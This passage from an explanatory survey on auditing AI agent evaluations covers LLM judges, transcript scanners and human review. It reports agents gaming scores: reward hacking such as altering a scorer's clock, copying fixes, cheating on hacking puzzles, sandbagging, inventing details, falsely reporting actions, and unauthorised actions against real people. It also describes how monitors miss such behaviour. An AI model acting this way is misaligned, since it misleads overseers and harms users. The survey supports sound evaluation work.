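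| Agent | Retail: passed | Retail: passed with no violation found | Airline: passed | Airline: passed with no violation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of passes contained a violation, depending on the agent and the desk. In retail, Mistral ranked above Kimi by the ordinary pass rate but below Kimi once the corrupt successes were removed. Mistral often made arithmetic errors in refund calculations and invented flight details. GPT-5 often promised an action after the customer confirmed it but never carried it out.

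The researchers read all 131 airline passes that the judge had flagged, and their percentages imply that they upheld 124. This is good evidence that most of the flagged violations were real, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. The judge was GPT-5, and some of the transcripts were its own. If it overlooks its own mistakes more often than other models' mistakes, part of its lead comes from that bias.

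Two other features of the study probably make the problem look worse than it is. First, the rule treats all violations alike, so telling a customer something slightly wrong about the policy disqualifies a pass just as a forbidden refund does. Second, faulty tasks may have caused some violations. If the researchers used the same airline tasks as Kirgis and colleagues, an agent could pass the nine with contradictory keys only by breaking the policy. Cao and colleagues also found defects in the benchmark. For example, the simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry the action out. Some of these runs passed by accident. Even so, it's hard to see how faulty tasks could explain invented flight details.

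A failing score can also hide harm. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. A database check would normally fail such a run, but it would also fail a run in which the agent issued no refund. In their comparison of coding agents, one that fails because of a minor syntax error and one that fails because it deleted an entire branch of the project each count as one failure.

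Two models with similar pass rates can therefore differ greatly in how much damage they do. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 of the sound airline tasks, in which the simulated customer presses the agent to make an exception to the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both old models, passed all five attempts at a task about equally often. But GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

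Some harm happens outside the simulated environment. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The agents had open internet access, and the institute had disabled some safety filters to see what the agents could do. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. A grader that checks for a secret string would not have detected those transfers.

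### The case for judging only outcomes

Some evaluators would reply that outcomes are what matter in the real world. An agent that reaches the goal by an unexpected route has shown that it can reach the goal, and the evaluator should not prescribe another route. Anyone worried about destructive actions can test for those separately.

Anthropic advises engineers to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because tests that require a particular sequence of tool calls often fail valid solutions. In one airline task from τ2-Bench, the successor to τ-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer, but the benchmark recorded a failure.

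Kirgis and colleagues answer that people who raise this objection are confusing a test with real use. A company that needs a bug fixed may not care whether the agent copied the repair from a newer version of the code. An evaluator should care, because the result is supposed to predict how the agent will do on bugs that nobody has fixed yet. It is therefore useful to ask whether the agent would still pass if the environment changed slightly. o3 could not have copied its two repairs without an internet connection. Separate safety tests are worth having, but they cover only the dangers that somebody anticipated.

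The reply seems right about prediction, but it does not justify grading every step. An evaluator can forbid an agent to delete other people's files without telling it how to fix the bug. Whether a shortcut should count also depends on the claim being tested. CAISI was right to discount GPT-4o's flood of data as evidence that the model can exploit the vulnerability in question. But the server did go down, so if the claim is about how much disruption the model could cause, throwing out that run would understate the danger.

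A broader definition of the outcome would also catch much of the concealed harm. Without a judge reading the steps, a program could check whether other files still exist, whether the refund was the right amount, and whether the final message to the customer matches the database. These checks would miss a copied answer, because it is identical to an honest one when the run ends. They would also have missed o3's reasoning in another test cited by Kirgis and colleagues, where the model considered deliberately doing badly on an assessment of its abilities and then gave an honest answer.

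## How are transcripts read to check a score?

Reviewers have to read transcripts to find copied answers, or refusals that a program scored as ordinary failures. Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts, so reviewers have to pick some and infer what the rest are like.

### Choosing what to read

Which transcripts to read depends on the claim the score is supposed to support. If the claim is that a model can't break into computers, the reader should search the failures for runs that failed for some reason other than lack of skill. If the claim is that a model repairs code well, the passes matter more, because some of the repairs may be copied. Kirgis and colleagues explain that the claim also determines how much proof is needed. A few confirmed cases are enough to warn a company that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases. The search for these cases should be broad, since a person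 can quickly dismiss false alarms. A claim about what causes failures needs a method that produces few false positives and few false negatives.

It makes sense to draw two separate samples. One is random, covers both passes and failures, and is the basis for any estimate of how often the judge is wrong. The other consists of suspicious runs. Dubois and colleagues list signs that a run deserves a closer look, and most of them have a likely explanation:

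| Sign | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| The agent passed in very few steps | It found a shortcut |
| It solved hard tasks but failed easy ones | The hard tasks leak answers, or the easy ones are broken |
| The score is just above or below the pass mark | A small grading error decided the result |
| Repeated attempts at one task got very different scores | The instructions are ambiguous, or the judge is unstable |
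| The run ended at a token or message limit | The limit stopped an agent that was making progress, or a tool was faulty |

A surprisingly high score is another sign. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a search for reward hacking, in which a model exploits the scoring or the setup to get a high score instead of doing the task. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, METR first read the runs with abnormally high scores. In the three groups of tasks where those runs turned out to be hacks, it then read every run by the same model and found far more cases. Many attempts at cheating had failed, so they hadn't produced high scores.

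Reading suspicious runs is a good way to find faults but a bad way to estimate how common they are. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and uses two language models to judge whether agents took them. The judges agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs. When people labelled 31 mostly difficult runs, each judge matched them on only 19 of the 25 where everyone gave a clear answer. Neither figure measures the judges' accuracy on ordinary runs, because the first only compares the judges with each other and the second comes from runs that the researchers chose for being hard.

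A reader can get through more transcripts by reading only the start and end of some, or about five turns on either side of an interesting moment. Dubois and colleagues suggest both, but they also recommend reading some transcripts in full. Someone who read only the start and end would miss anything that went wrong in the middle.

### Reading without seeing the verdict

A reader who knows that the judge called a run harmful may start looking for the harm, so it is better to hide the verdict until the reader has recorded their own, and to hide the model's name if possible. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts independently labelled 100 randomly chosen transcripts, 20 from each of five agent setups, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They received exactly the same information as the judge, so any disagreement came from how they read it.

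Showing people the same shortened transcript as the judge is right for testing the judge, but too narrow for checking a score, because they can't see what was cut. At least some readers should have the whole transcript and the rules the agent was supposed to follow.

A fixed scoring sheet keeps readers from changing their standards halfway through. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists scored 100 transcripts on a sheet with an entry for each rubric criterion. Their instructions were not to add or revise criteria, and to rely on evidence in the transcript instead of guesses about the model's intent. For a safety score, the sheet could also have a space for the number of the message that settled the verdict, and another for problems that the rubric doesn't cover. Without the second space, readers may apply a flawed rubric correctly and never report its flaws.

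The sheet also shows whether most disagreements go in the same direction. The psychologists and the judge gave the same mark on 91.8% of 1,080 items, and where they differed, the judge had most often given full credit for something the psychologists considered half done. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used a judge to label how coding agents reasoned about their own cheating. The judge agreed with a human reader on all but ten of 150 randomly drawn runs (93.3%). It called 30.1% of all 491 runs deceptive, while the reader called 24.0% of the 150 deceptive. The different samples may explain part of the gap, but the ten disagreements could explain all of it if nearly all were runs that only the judge called deceptive.

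### How many transcripts are enough

Suppose a reader checks *n* randomly chosen transcripts and finds no judge errors. If the judge's true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the error rate. If the reader finds no errors in 300 transcripts, the upper end is about 1%, because a judge with a 1% error rate would make no errors on 300 transcripts only 4.9% of the time.

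The rule comes from medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who see a complication rate of zero in a small group of patients. They give it for samples of more than 30. Applied to transcripts of 10,000 words, which take about 40 minutes each at 250 words a minute, it gives:

| Transcripts read, no errors found | Error rate could still be as high as | Reading time |
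|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 33 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 67 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 200 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 hours |

If the reader finds an error, the limit rises. One error in 300 transcripts puts it at about 1.6%.

The limit applies only to the group the transcripts came from. If the judge flagged 2% of all runs, a random sample of 300 will contain about six flagged runs. Even if all six flags are correct, that result is compatible with a judge whose flags are wrong 39% of the time. To estimate how often flags are wrong, the reader has to draw a separate sample of flagged runs. The same applies to passes and failures when one of the two is rare.

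The rule also assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't when agents attempt each task repeatedly. A faulty answer key causes the same error on all ten attempts at a task. For that kind of fault, 300 transcripts from 30 tasks provide little more information than 30 transcripts, and the limit is closer to 10% than to 1%.

Reading transcripts at random is a poor way to find rare behaviour. METR found that o3 hacked its reward in 0.7% of its HCAST runs. A reader who drew 100 of those runs at random would have about an even chance of seeing no hacking. This is why CAISI warns that spot checks may miss cheating, and why evaluators use software to search the transcripts that people don't have time to read.

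### What 6,390 cyber transcripts contained

In 2025, UK AISI published a detailed account of such a search. It had tested nine models from two developers on 71 hacking tasks, with ten attempts per model at each task, for a total of 6,390 transcripts. In each task, the agent had to find a secret string, called a flag, and enter it through a "submit" tool, with no limit on guesses. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens.

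The score was the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. The newest model from each developer solved 55%. UK AISI wanted to know whether anything in the transcripts made these scores a poor guide to what the models could do.

The researchers first read some failed attempts at ten of the tasks. One model, which they call B4, kept refusing, often by typing its refusal into the submit tool. They then counted the messages in every transcript. About 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and in those, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 called the submit tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

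The tool compared each of B4's apologies with the flag and reported an incorrect submission. The agent software then gave B4 another turn, and B4 apologised again. This could continue until the attempt reached its limit. The score then correctly recorded that B4 hadn't found the flag, as it would for an ordinary failure.

UK AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused. It didn't rerun them with the refusals removed, so nobody knows how much higher the score would have been. If the refusals had been spread evenly, seven of the ten attempts at each task would have remained, and the score might have changed little. But B4 barely used the tools for running code on seven of the ten unsolved tasks that the researchers plotted, so the refusals were probably concentrated on certain tasks. In a test of dangerous abilities, a score that is too low is worse than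 one that is too high, because a user who got around the refusals might find B4 much better at hacking than its score indicated.

Other models gave up without refusing. A1, B2 and B3 would try a task for a while, then say it was impossible, ask for help, or write instructions for a user who wasn't there. Whenever a model sent a message without using a tool, the software prompted it to continue, and these exchanges used up tokens and filled the context window. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a short summary of the study, reports that two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although they were instructed to use one every turn. Different instructions might have kept those models working. The researchers also found that two models from developer A hardly used their reasoning mode, although it was set to "high".

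To measure how often models gave up, the researchers used GPT-4.1 as a scanner, an automated search over transcripts for a stated feature. It checked each message separately for the equivalent of a given sentence, such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided". The researchers had first tried giving it whole transcripts, but the answers were less reliable. Scanning 90 long transcripts for one sentence cost about £30. At that price, scanning all 6,390 would cost around £2,100 per sentence, and probably less because successful attempts are shorter.

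The study has clear weaknesses, most of which UK AISI acknowledges. The researchers had no fixed protocol for reading transcripts. They only spot-checked the scanner's answers, and the scanner had no access to the tool calls or the models' reasoning. But the study didn't rely on the scanner for its most serious finding. A person noticed the fault in a small sample, and counts of messages and tool calls confirmed it.

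### Searching with scanners

Keyword search worked on B4 because B4 always refused in nearly the same words. It failed for Dubois and colleagues because their models worded refusals in many ways, especially across model generations, and some stopped halfway through a task.

The team's seven-step method is meant to avoid building a scanner on guesses about wording. The evaluator states the purpose of the analysis, collects the transcripts in a database and reads some of them before narrowing the question to something a scanner can detect. The evaluator then builds the scanner, validates it against human labels and uses the results. In the team's example, a vague worry about low scores became the question of whether agents were refusing, with four possible answers: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, an indirect refusal, and a refusal to attempt the task.

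On 400 transcripts labelled by a researcher, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals and chose the right one of the four answers 99.0% of the time. The check still showed that the rubric's definition of an indirect refusal didn't mention agents abandoning a task by claiming it was unsolvable. The team added this and ran the scanner again on the same transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues recommend holding back some transcripts while refining the rubric, because a rubric tends to fit the examples that shaped it.

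The team built its scanner with Inspect Scout, an open-source program that runs scanners over thousands of transcripts in parallel. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes ready-made scanners for refusals, for signs that a model knows it is in a test, and for attempts to use tools that aren't available. Missing tools can lower a score considerably. Docent, a similar program from the research group Transluce, revealed that agents on InterCode, a benchmark that includes hacking tasks, kept trying to use software packages that weren't installed. Installing them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%.

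CAISI built a panel of three reviewer models to find the cheating described earlier. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), each reviewer gets the transcript and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. An "other" category covers new methods. Each reviewer returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

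The reviewers also see the original score and the intended solution. Their reading doesn't have to be blind, because CAISI was asking them how the agent had passed, not whether it had. They had trouble telling from the transcript alone whether the agent had succeeded, and knowing the intended solution made them much less likely to mistake an honest success for a shortcut. CAISI found it useful to start with reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search, and then tighten the rubric after reading the flags, because a rubric that is too narrow at the start gives the evaluator no flags to learn from.

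In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) used a language model, a search program and human readers to look for cheating. They ran 22 models on 23 Cybench hacking puzzles under three prompts, which produced 1,518 transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each one for signs of cheating. The researchers read several hundred transcripts themselves and found that Sonnet did well on short ones but missed signs in those with more than 100 messages, such as a search for the flag file at step 200. They therefore added a program that looked for suspicious commands and search terms. Sonnet rechecked each case where its result differed from the program's, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. If neither Sonnet nor the program found signs of cheating in a transcript, the team generally accepted that result without reading the transcript, so the number of cases that both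 missed is unknown.

When the prompt had no rule against cheating, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) contained signs of it. CAISI had found cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench runs. The studies are hard to compare because Kouremetis and colleagues gave the agents web search tools and defined cheating more broadly, counting a pass as cheated if the agent tried to cheat at any point, even if it then found the flag honestly.

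That definition weakens the conclusion that cheating inflated scores by up to five times. With no rule against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles, but only eight cleanly. When a short instruction told it to solve the puzzles legitimately, it passed 20, all cleanly. Unless the audit missed a lot of cheating in the second case, the model could already solve the puzzles legitimately, and the eight clean passes understated that ability. Across all the models, the strictest prompt reduced total passes only from 210 to 185 and raised clean passes from 132 to 174. The transcripts are good evidence that models often take shortcuts when nobody forbids them, but weaker evidence that the models needed those shortcuts to pass.

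### How accurate are scanners?

The best public measurement of scanner accuracy comes from METR (2025), which built MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts. METR tested its scanners on the 2,690 transcripts that people had reviewed. The best scanners caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless runs. METR chose 5% because that was about as many false alarms as its staff could read during an evaluation.

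The rarity problem affects scanners as well as judges. If 0.7% of runs contain reward hacking, as with o3 on HCAST, a scanner with these error rates would flag about 56 of 1,000 runs. About six of those flags would be correct, and the scanner would miss one run that did contain reward hacking. Reading 56 runs is much less work than reading 1,000, but counting every flag as reward hacking would give a rate of 5.6% instead of 0.7%. METR reads the flagged runs by hand.

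Some of the missed cases were obvious. In one run, an agent that had to speed up a program changed the scorer's clock so that the program appeared to run 1,000 times faster. In a code comment, the agent called this a "performance trick". The scanner, o4-mini, gave the run a cheating score of 0 and wrote that the agent hadn't tampered with any timers.

A judge's accuracy depends on the transcripts and the question. On another collection, *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports that a language-model judge caught 71% of reward hacking at the same false positive rate of 5%. The paper's own small model, trained only for this task, caught 83% at roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judges with human labels on 200 coding runs. The judges agreed well with people on narrower questions, such as whether the agent had left its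 environment intact. They struggled to tell whether it had followed its instructions, because that requires tracking every action through a long log.

Comparing the results of two different searches can help estimate how many cases both missed. METR compared its search for high scores with a language-model scanner on one set of runs. The scanner found four cases of reward hacking and the search for high scores found three. Two of these were the same, so the methods found five cases in total. If the two methods miss cases independently, the expected total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, so both missed about one case. Five cases are far too few for a firm estimate, and the estimate will be too low if both methods overlook the same subtle hacks. METR warns that there may have been much more reward hacking than it found.

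### Who checks the scanner?

One objection is that a language model reading transcripts is another judge that nobody has audited. If the first judge needed checking, so does this one, and so does whatever checks it. Having a strong model read million-token transcripts several times also costs money that an evaluator could spend on more test runs.

Kirgis and colleagues reply to this objection that log analysis can be useful without being perfect. Looking for one specific behaviour in a given text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still analyse transcripts competently. They also argue that reading transcripts is cheaper than running more tests, and that an evaluator learns more from reading a few closely.

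They seem right about the money, since more runs of B4 would only have produced more apologies. The argument that reading is easier holds only for some questions. It fits the refusal scanner's near-perfect results, but o4-mini missed the altered clock even though it was a specific, clearly visible behaviour.

A person can end the regress of models checking models, at least for flags. If a scanner gives a message number with each flag, a reader can quickly confirm or reject most of them, and how the scanner reached them then no longer matters. A second model can't replace that reader. The two judges agreed on 23 of the hard BaitBench cases, but people confirmed their shared verdict on only 18 of those.

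Reading only flagged transcripts can't reveal what the scanner missed, so somebody also has to read a random sample of the unflagged ones. By the 3/*n* rule, if 300 sampled runs are all clean, up to 1% of the unflagged runs could still contain the behaviour, which is more than o3's entire measured rate of reward hacking. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean transcripts, or a working year of reading. The objection therefore has a practical answer for common faults such as B4's refusals, but only a partial one for rare faults. An evaluator who reports that a scanner found nothing should also report how often that scanner finds cases that people have planted or confirmed.

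### What a transcript leaves out

All these methods assume that the transcript contains what the reader needs. Kirgis and colleagues say that missing context is the most common obstacle to log analysis. An agent's instructions may come from the benchmark, the agent software and the model's provider, so it can be hard to reconstruct what the agent saw. A reader who doesn't have the rules can't tell whether the agent broke them. The log should also include the grader's input, rubric and decision. Otherwise a reader may find that a verdict was wrong but be unable to find out why.

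Tool outputs are easy to leave out of a log because they are long and dull, but some problems can't be discovered without them. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark". Dubois and colleagues point out that researchers discovered only later that the model could have inferred from this path that it was being tested.

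A more serious gap is the agent's reasoning, which outside evaluators often see only in part or not at all. METR tested the effect of this by removing the reasoning from the transcripts that its scanners read. Detection of reward hacking barely changed, because the hack is usually visible in the code, but detection of sandbagging got worse. An agent that deliberately gives a wrong answer can leave a transcript that looks just like an honest mistake. METR expects some sandbagging to be undetectable from any single transcript and suggests looking for odd patterns across many tasks instead. Even the 78% detection rate is probably inflated, because METR had told the agents to sandbag and the resulting examples were often obvious.

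An evaluator can sometimes get limited access to hidden reasoning. METR wrote a classifier for signs of reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on the private reasoning from 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI then shared the 15 highest-scoring cases and ten random ones from the rest. METR read the 15 and confirmed that they contained reasoning about reward hacking. This is a useful check on the cases the classifier flagged, but ten random cases are too few to estimate well how many it missed. Even if none of the ten contained such reasoning, up to a quarter of the remaining cases might.

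Finally, the readers can be wrong. METR found that some hacks are easy to recognise because the model describes them, while others take familiarity with the task and a careful reading of the code. Careful people can also disagree about what counts, as the two teams that reviewed τ-Bench Airline did. In one task METR reviewed, agents often wrote code to read an answer file that they wrongly believed they had. METR counted this as reward hacking, though it acknowledges that it may not be cheating, since the answers didn't exist. METR expects human review to become less trustworthy as models improve, because it will get harder to tell a clever optimisation from a hack.

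## How is a judge audited before its scores are used?

An audit measures a judge's error rates on the kind of transcripts it will score. Evaluators finalize the rubric, draw a sample of transcripts, have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts, and calculate the error rates. They then check that the verdicts stay the same when only unimportant details change. A mistake at any of these steps can make the judge look better or worse than it is.

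### Giving people and the judge the same question

In their log-analysis guide, Dubois and colleagues advise putting all the criteria for each verdict in the rubric, including definitions and examples. The judge's prompt should add only procedural instructions, such as the output format. If an engineer adds "ignore fictional violence" to the prompt but not the rubric, human graders and the judge will apply different rules, and their disagreements will no longer measure the judge's errors.

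*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tried to induce models to adopt a particular false claim and labelled each answer by whether it adopted that claim. The judge, however, could flag any statement that conflicted with the source documents. People reviewed 25 of the judge's apparent false alarms and confirmed none. In 22 cases the answer contained a different error, in two the label was wrong, and one case was unclear. Scoring the judge against the original labels alone would have counted correct verdicts as mistakes.

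Labelling usually exposes gaps in a rubric, so it helps to start with a practice batch and draw fresh transcripts for the audit itself.

### Sampling the judge's negatives

Checking only the transcripts that a judge flagged shows how many of its flags are wrong, but not what it missed. Suppose a judge scores 10,000 transcripts and flags 300. People then read a random sample from each group:

| Judge's verdict | Transcripts | Read by people | Harmful among those read | Estimated harmful in the group |
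|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 300 | 150 | 120 (80%) | 240 |
| Safe | 9,700 | 300 | 3 (1%) | 97 |

Human reviewers read half of the transcripts the judge had flagged and only about 3% of the others. They found 123 harmful transcripts, 120 of which the judge had flagged. Scaling these counts up to the full groups gives an estimate that the judge missed 97 of 337 harmful transcripts, a miss rate of 29%, with a false positive rate of about 0.6%. Without scaling, the miss rate would be 2.4%, which is too low because reviewers read a much smaller share of the transcripts the judge didn't flag.

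The miss rate is also very uncertain, because it depends on three transcripts. The 95% interval for the share of harmful transcripts among the unflagged ones is about 0.3% to 2.9% (by Wilson's method, which suits small counts), which puts the miss rate between 12% and 54%.

Items for human labeling have to be drawn at random within each group. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested an auditing method on simulated judges that shared most of their errors, or that all failed together on about 8% of items. Its estimates remained valid because they relied on randomly drawn human labels, not on the judges' accuracy. Bad judges only increased the number of labels needed. If a verdict is so rare that random draws contain almost no examples, Dubois and colleagues suggest collecting more data or writing artificial examples.

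There is no agreed sample size for auditing a judge. Dubois and colleagues list it as an open question and used a quarter of their own dataset. Many audits are much smaller. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students in security labelled 50 findings without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with each other every time and with the judge on 48, or 96%. The 95% interval is roughly 87% to 99%, so the judge could be wrong about as many as one finding in eight.

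In both of its errors, the judge rejected a correct finding. The researchers also checked every finding the judge accepted in the full evaluation, and only one was wrong. They therefore know much more about how often it wrongly accepts findings than about how often it wrongly rejects them.

### Errors in the human labels

One careful reader is enough for a factual question, such as whether a tool call failed, but Dubois and colleagues recommend several readers for judging harm. The readers should not see the judge's verdicts or know what result the researchers expect, and they should receive the transcripts in random order.

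Even careful labels contain mistakes, and when the behaviour is rare, a few mistakes can badly distort an audit. For example, a perfect judge scores 1,000 transcripts, 20 of them harmful. A reader labels those 20 correctly but also labels 2% of the harmless transcripts, about 20, as harmful. Measured against these labels, the judge appears to miss about 20 of 40 harmful transcripts, or 50%.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that error rates calculated this way measure the judge's agreement with the reader, not its correctness. The paper gives a correction that evaluators can use if they know the reader's own error rates, but it assumes the reader and the judge make mistakes independently. That assumption fails if both mistake the same fluent but useless recipe for a useful one.

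A second reading catches some mistakes in the human labels used to audit a judge. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), people labelled replies once, and the judge disagreed with them on 84. Reviewers then reread all 84, seeing only the request and the reply. They overturned the human label for 16 of the judge's 74 apparent misses and 2 of its 10 apparent false alarms, so about a fifth of the judge's apparent errors were labelling errors.

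Rereading only the replies where the judge and the first reader disagreed favours the judge. Each overturned label removes an error from the judge's count, but mistakes that both made are never rechecked. Adding some randomly chosen agreements to the second batch would show how common these shared mistakes are.

### Why 95% agreement can mean nothing

Many papers validate a judge by reporting how often it agreed with people. But if people label five of 100 transcripts harmful, a judge that calls every transcript safe agrees with them 95% of the time while missing all five harmful ones.

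Cohen's kappa is meant to expose this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each kept their own proportion of positive verdicts but assigned them at random. Here people label 95% of the transcripts safe and the judge labels 100% safe, so they would match 95% of the time by chance. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.95) / 0.05, or zero.

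A good judge can also produce the same level of agreement. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a judge agreed with one annotator on 95 of 100 examples and with another on 96, with kappas of 0.90 and 0.92. The researchers drew examples from both verdicts. If each verdict makes up half the sample, chance agreement is 50%, and a judge that always gave the same answer would be right half the time.

On the usual scale, as *Whose Safety?* (2026) sets it out, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. These labels are misleading because kappa depends on how common the behaviour is in the sample. Take the judge from the earlier examples, with a false positive rate of 10% and a miss rate of 15%:

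| Share of the sample that is harmful | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| 2% | 89.9% | 0.23 |

Both rows describe the same judge. The low kappa is somewhat informative, since about six in seven of the judge's flags in the second sample are false. But it can't be compared with a kappa from another sample, and it doesn't show which kind of error the judge makes. Kappa also drops sharply when nearly every item is positive, as *AdversaBench* (2026) describes in attacks on a weak model.

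Collot and colleagues argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when human labels are treated as the truth, because the goal is then accuracy, not consistency between two equal raters. They prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on harmful transcripts and its accuracy on harmless ones. Balanced accuracy is 87.5% in both rows of the table.

Some researchers replace kappa with a measure that stays high on lopsided samples. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement, Gwet's AC1 and PABAK (twice the raw agreement minus one) instead of kappa. These measures err in the opposite direction from kappa, because they can make a poor judge look excellent. The judge that calls all 100 transcripts safe catches no unsafe ones, yet its AC1 is about 0.95 and its PABAK is 0.90.

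Blaming a low kappa on the rarity of violations can also hide a real failure. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, the judges agreed well with people about whether a coding agent had left its environment intact, yet Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of −0.01 on that question. The paper attributes this to a few disagreements pulling kappa down when violations are rare. But if people flag two of 200 runs and the judge flags two different ones, they agree on 98% of the runs and kappa is −0.01, even though the judge missed both violations. When violations are that rare, a negative kappa means that the judge almost certainly found none of the ones people flagged.

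A single average can also hide a weak criterion. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), clinical researchers tested judges that scored replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Three judges had overall kappas between 0.56 and 0.75, but their kappas on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Reporting the four confusion-matrix counts for each criterion avoids most of these problems, because readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

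### The UK AI Security Institute's framework

A judge that misreads one model's transcripts more often than another's can reverse the models' ranking, so an audit needs a separate error rate for each tested model and condition. Dividing the labels this way leaves few in each group. If an audit splits 300 labelled harmless transcripts evenly among five models, each model has 60, and a judge that makes no errors on those 60 could still have a false positive rate of 5%.

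In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* proposed auditing the judge and comparing the tested models in a single statistical analysis. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, give the details. They mostly use scores from 1 to 10, but for a yes-or-no verdict the simplest version would be:

log-odds of a positive verdict = baseline + grader effect + tested-model effect

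The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of a positive verdict and the chance of a negative one. The grader is either a person or the judge, and both label the same transcripts. A positive effect for the judge means it flags more transcripts than people do. The tested-model effect shows which model gets more positive verdicts after allowing for this difference between the judge and people.

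Evaluators can then add terms to test for suspected biases. A term for each pairing of grader and tested model shows whether the judge is harsher on one model than people are, which is the error that reverses rankings. Another term can show whether the judge's scores depend on the length of the reply. Because the analysis is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible values for each effect. If there are many graders, it can also use data from all of them to improve the estimates for each one, which helps when some of them labelled only a few transcripts.

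The framework can also separate noise from a consistent difference in standards. In one example, the chance-corrected agreement score between people and judges was below zero, and people consistently gave higher scores than the judges did. When the researchers adjusted for each grader's average tendency to score high or low, agreement rose substantially. An evaluator with that result could recalibrate the judge instead of replacing it.

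All the examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover patterns the researchers built in, but not that real judges' errors are this simple. The simplest version can also miss errors that cancel out. For example, at a true rate of 40%, the judge with error rates of 10% and 15% would have a grader effect of about zero. The framework is therefore useful alongside the confusion matrix but doesn't replace it.

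### Testing whether the verdicts are stable

The first stability test is to run the judge again on the same transcripts. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), each judge rated every reply ten times with some randomness switched on, and at least one rating in five differed from that judge's most common rating for the reply. These were quality ratings on a scale, so yes-or-no safety verdicts may vary less.

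Rerunning the judge also provides a baseline for the other tests. If 4% of verdicts change on a plain rerun and 6% change after someone rewords the rubric, the rewording accounts for only about two percentage points. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) subtracts rerun changes this way when testing judges on reworded safety policies. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by rewording. Its kappa between the two wordings was only moderate, but most of its changes were rerun noise.

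The Judge Reliability Harness is open-source software from RAND, an American research organisation, that automates such tests. It uses a language model to alter replies in two ways, according to *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). Some changes should not affect the verdict, such as extra blank lines, a paraphrase or a longer version. Others should reverse it, such as rewriting a safe reply so that it breaks the rubric. The second kind matters because a judge that calls every reply safe would pass every test of the first kind.

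The team tested four judges on about ten replies from each of several benchmarks. The table gives the average share of verdicts that matched the expected one on two safety benchmarks:

| Change to the reply | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| None (identical copies) | 68% | 83% |
| Layout only, three versions | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 77% | 65% |
| Rewritten to reverse the verdict | 63% | 50% |

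The researchers conclude that formatting changes generally do more damage than wording changes, with FORTRESS as an exception. The first row weakens that conclusion. If the team scored identical copies the same way as the other tests, the judges failed on about a third of the HarmBench copies before anyone changed the layout. Layout then accounts for a drop of 6 to 18 points, which is weak evidence with so few replies.

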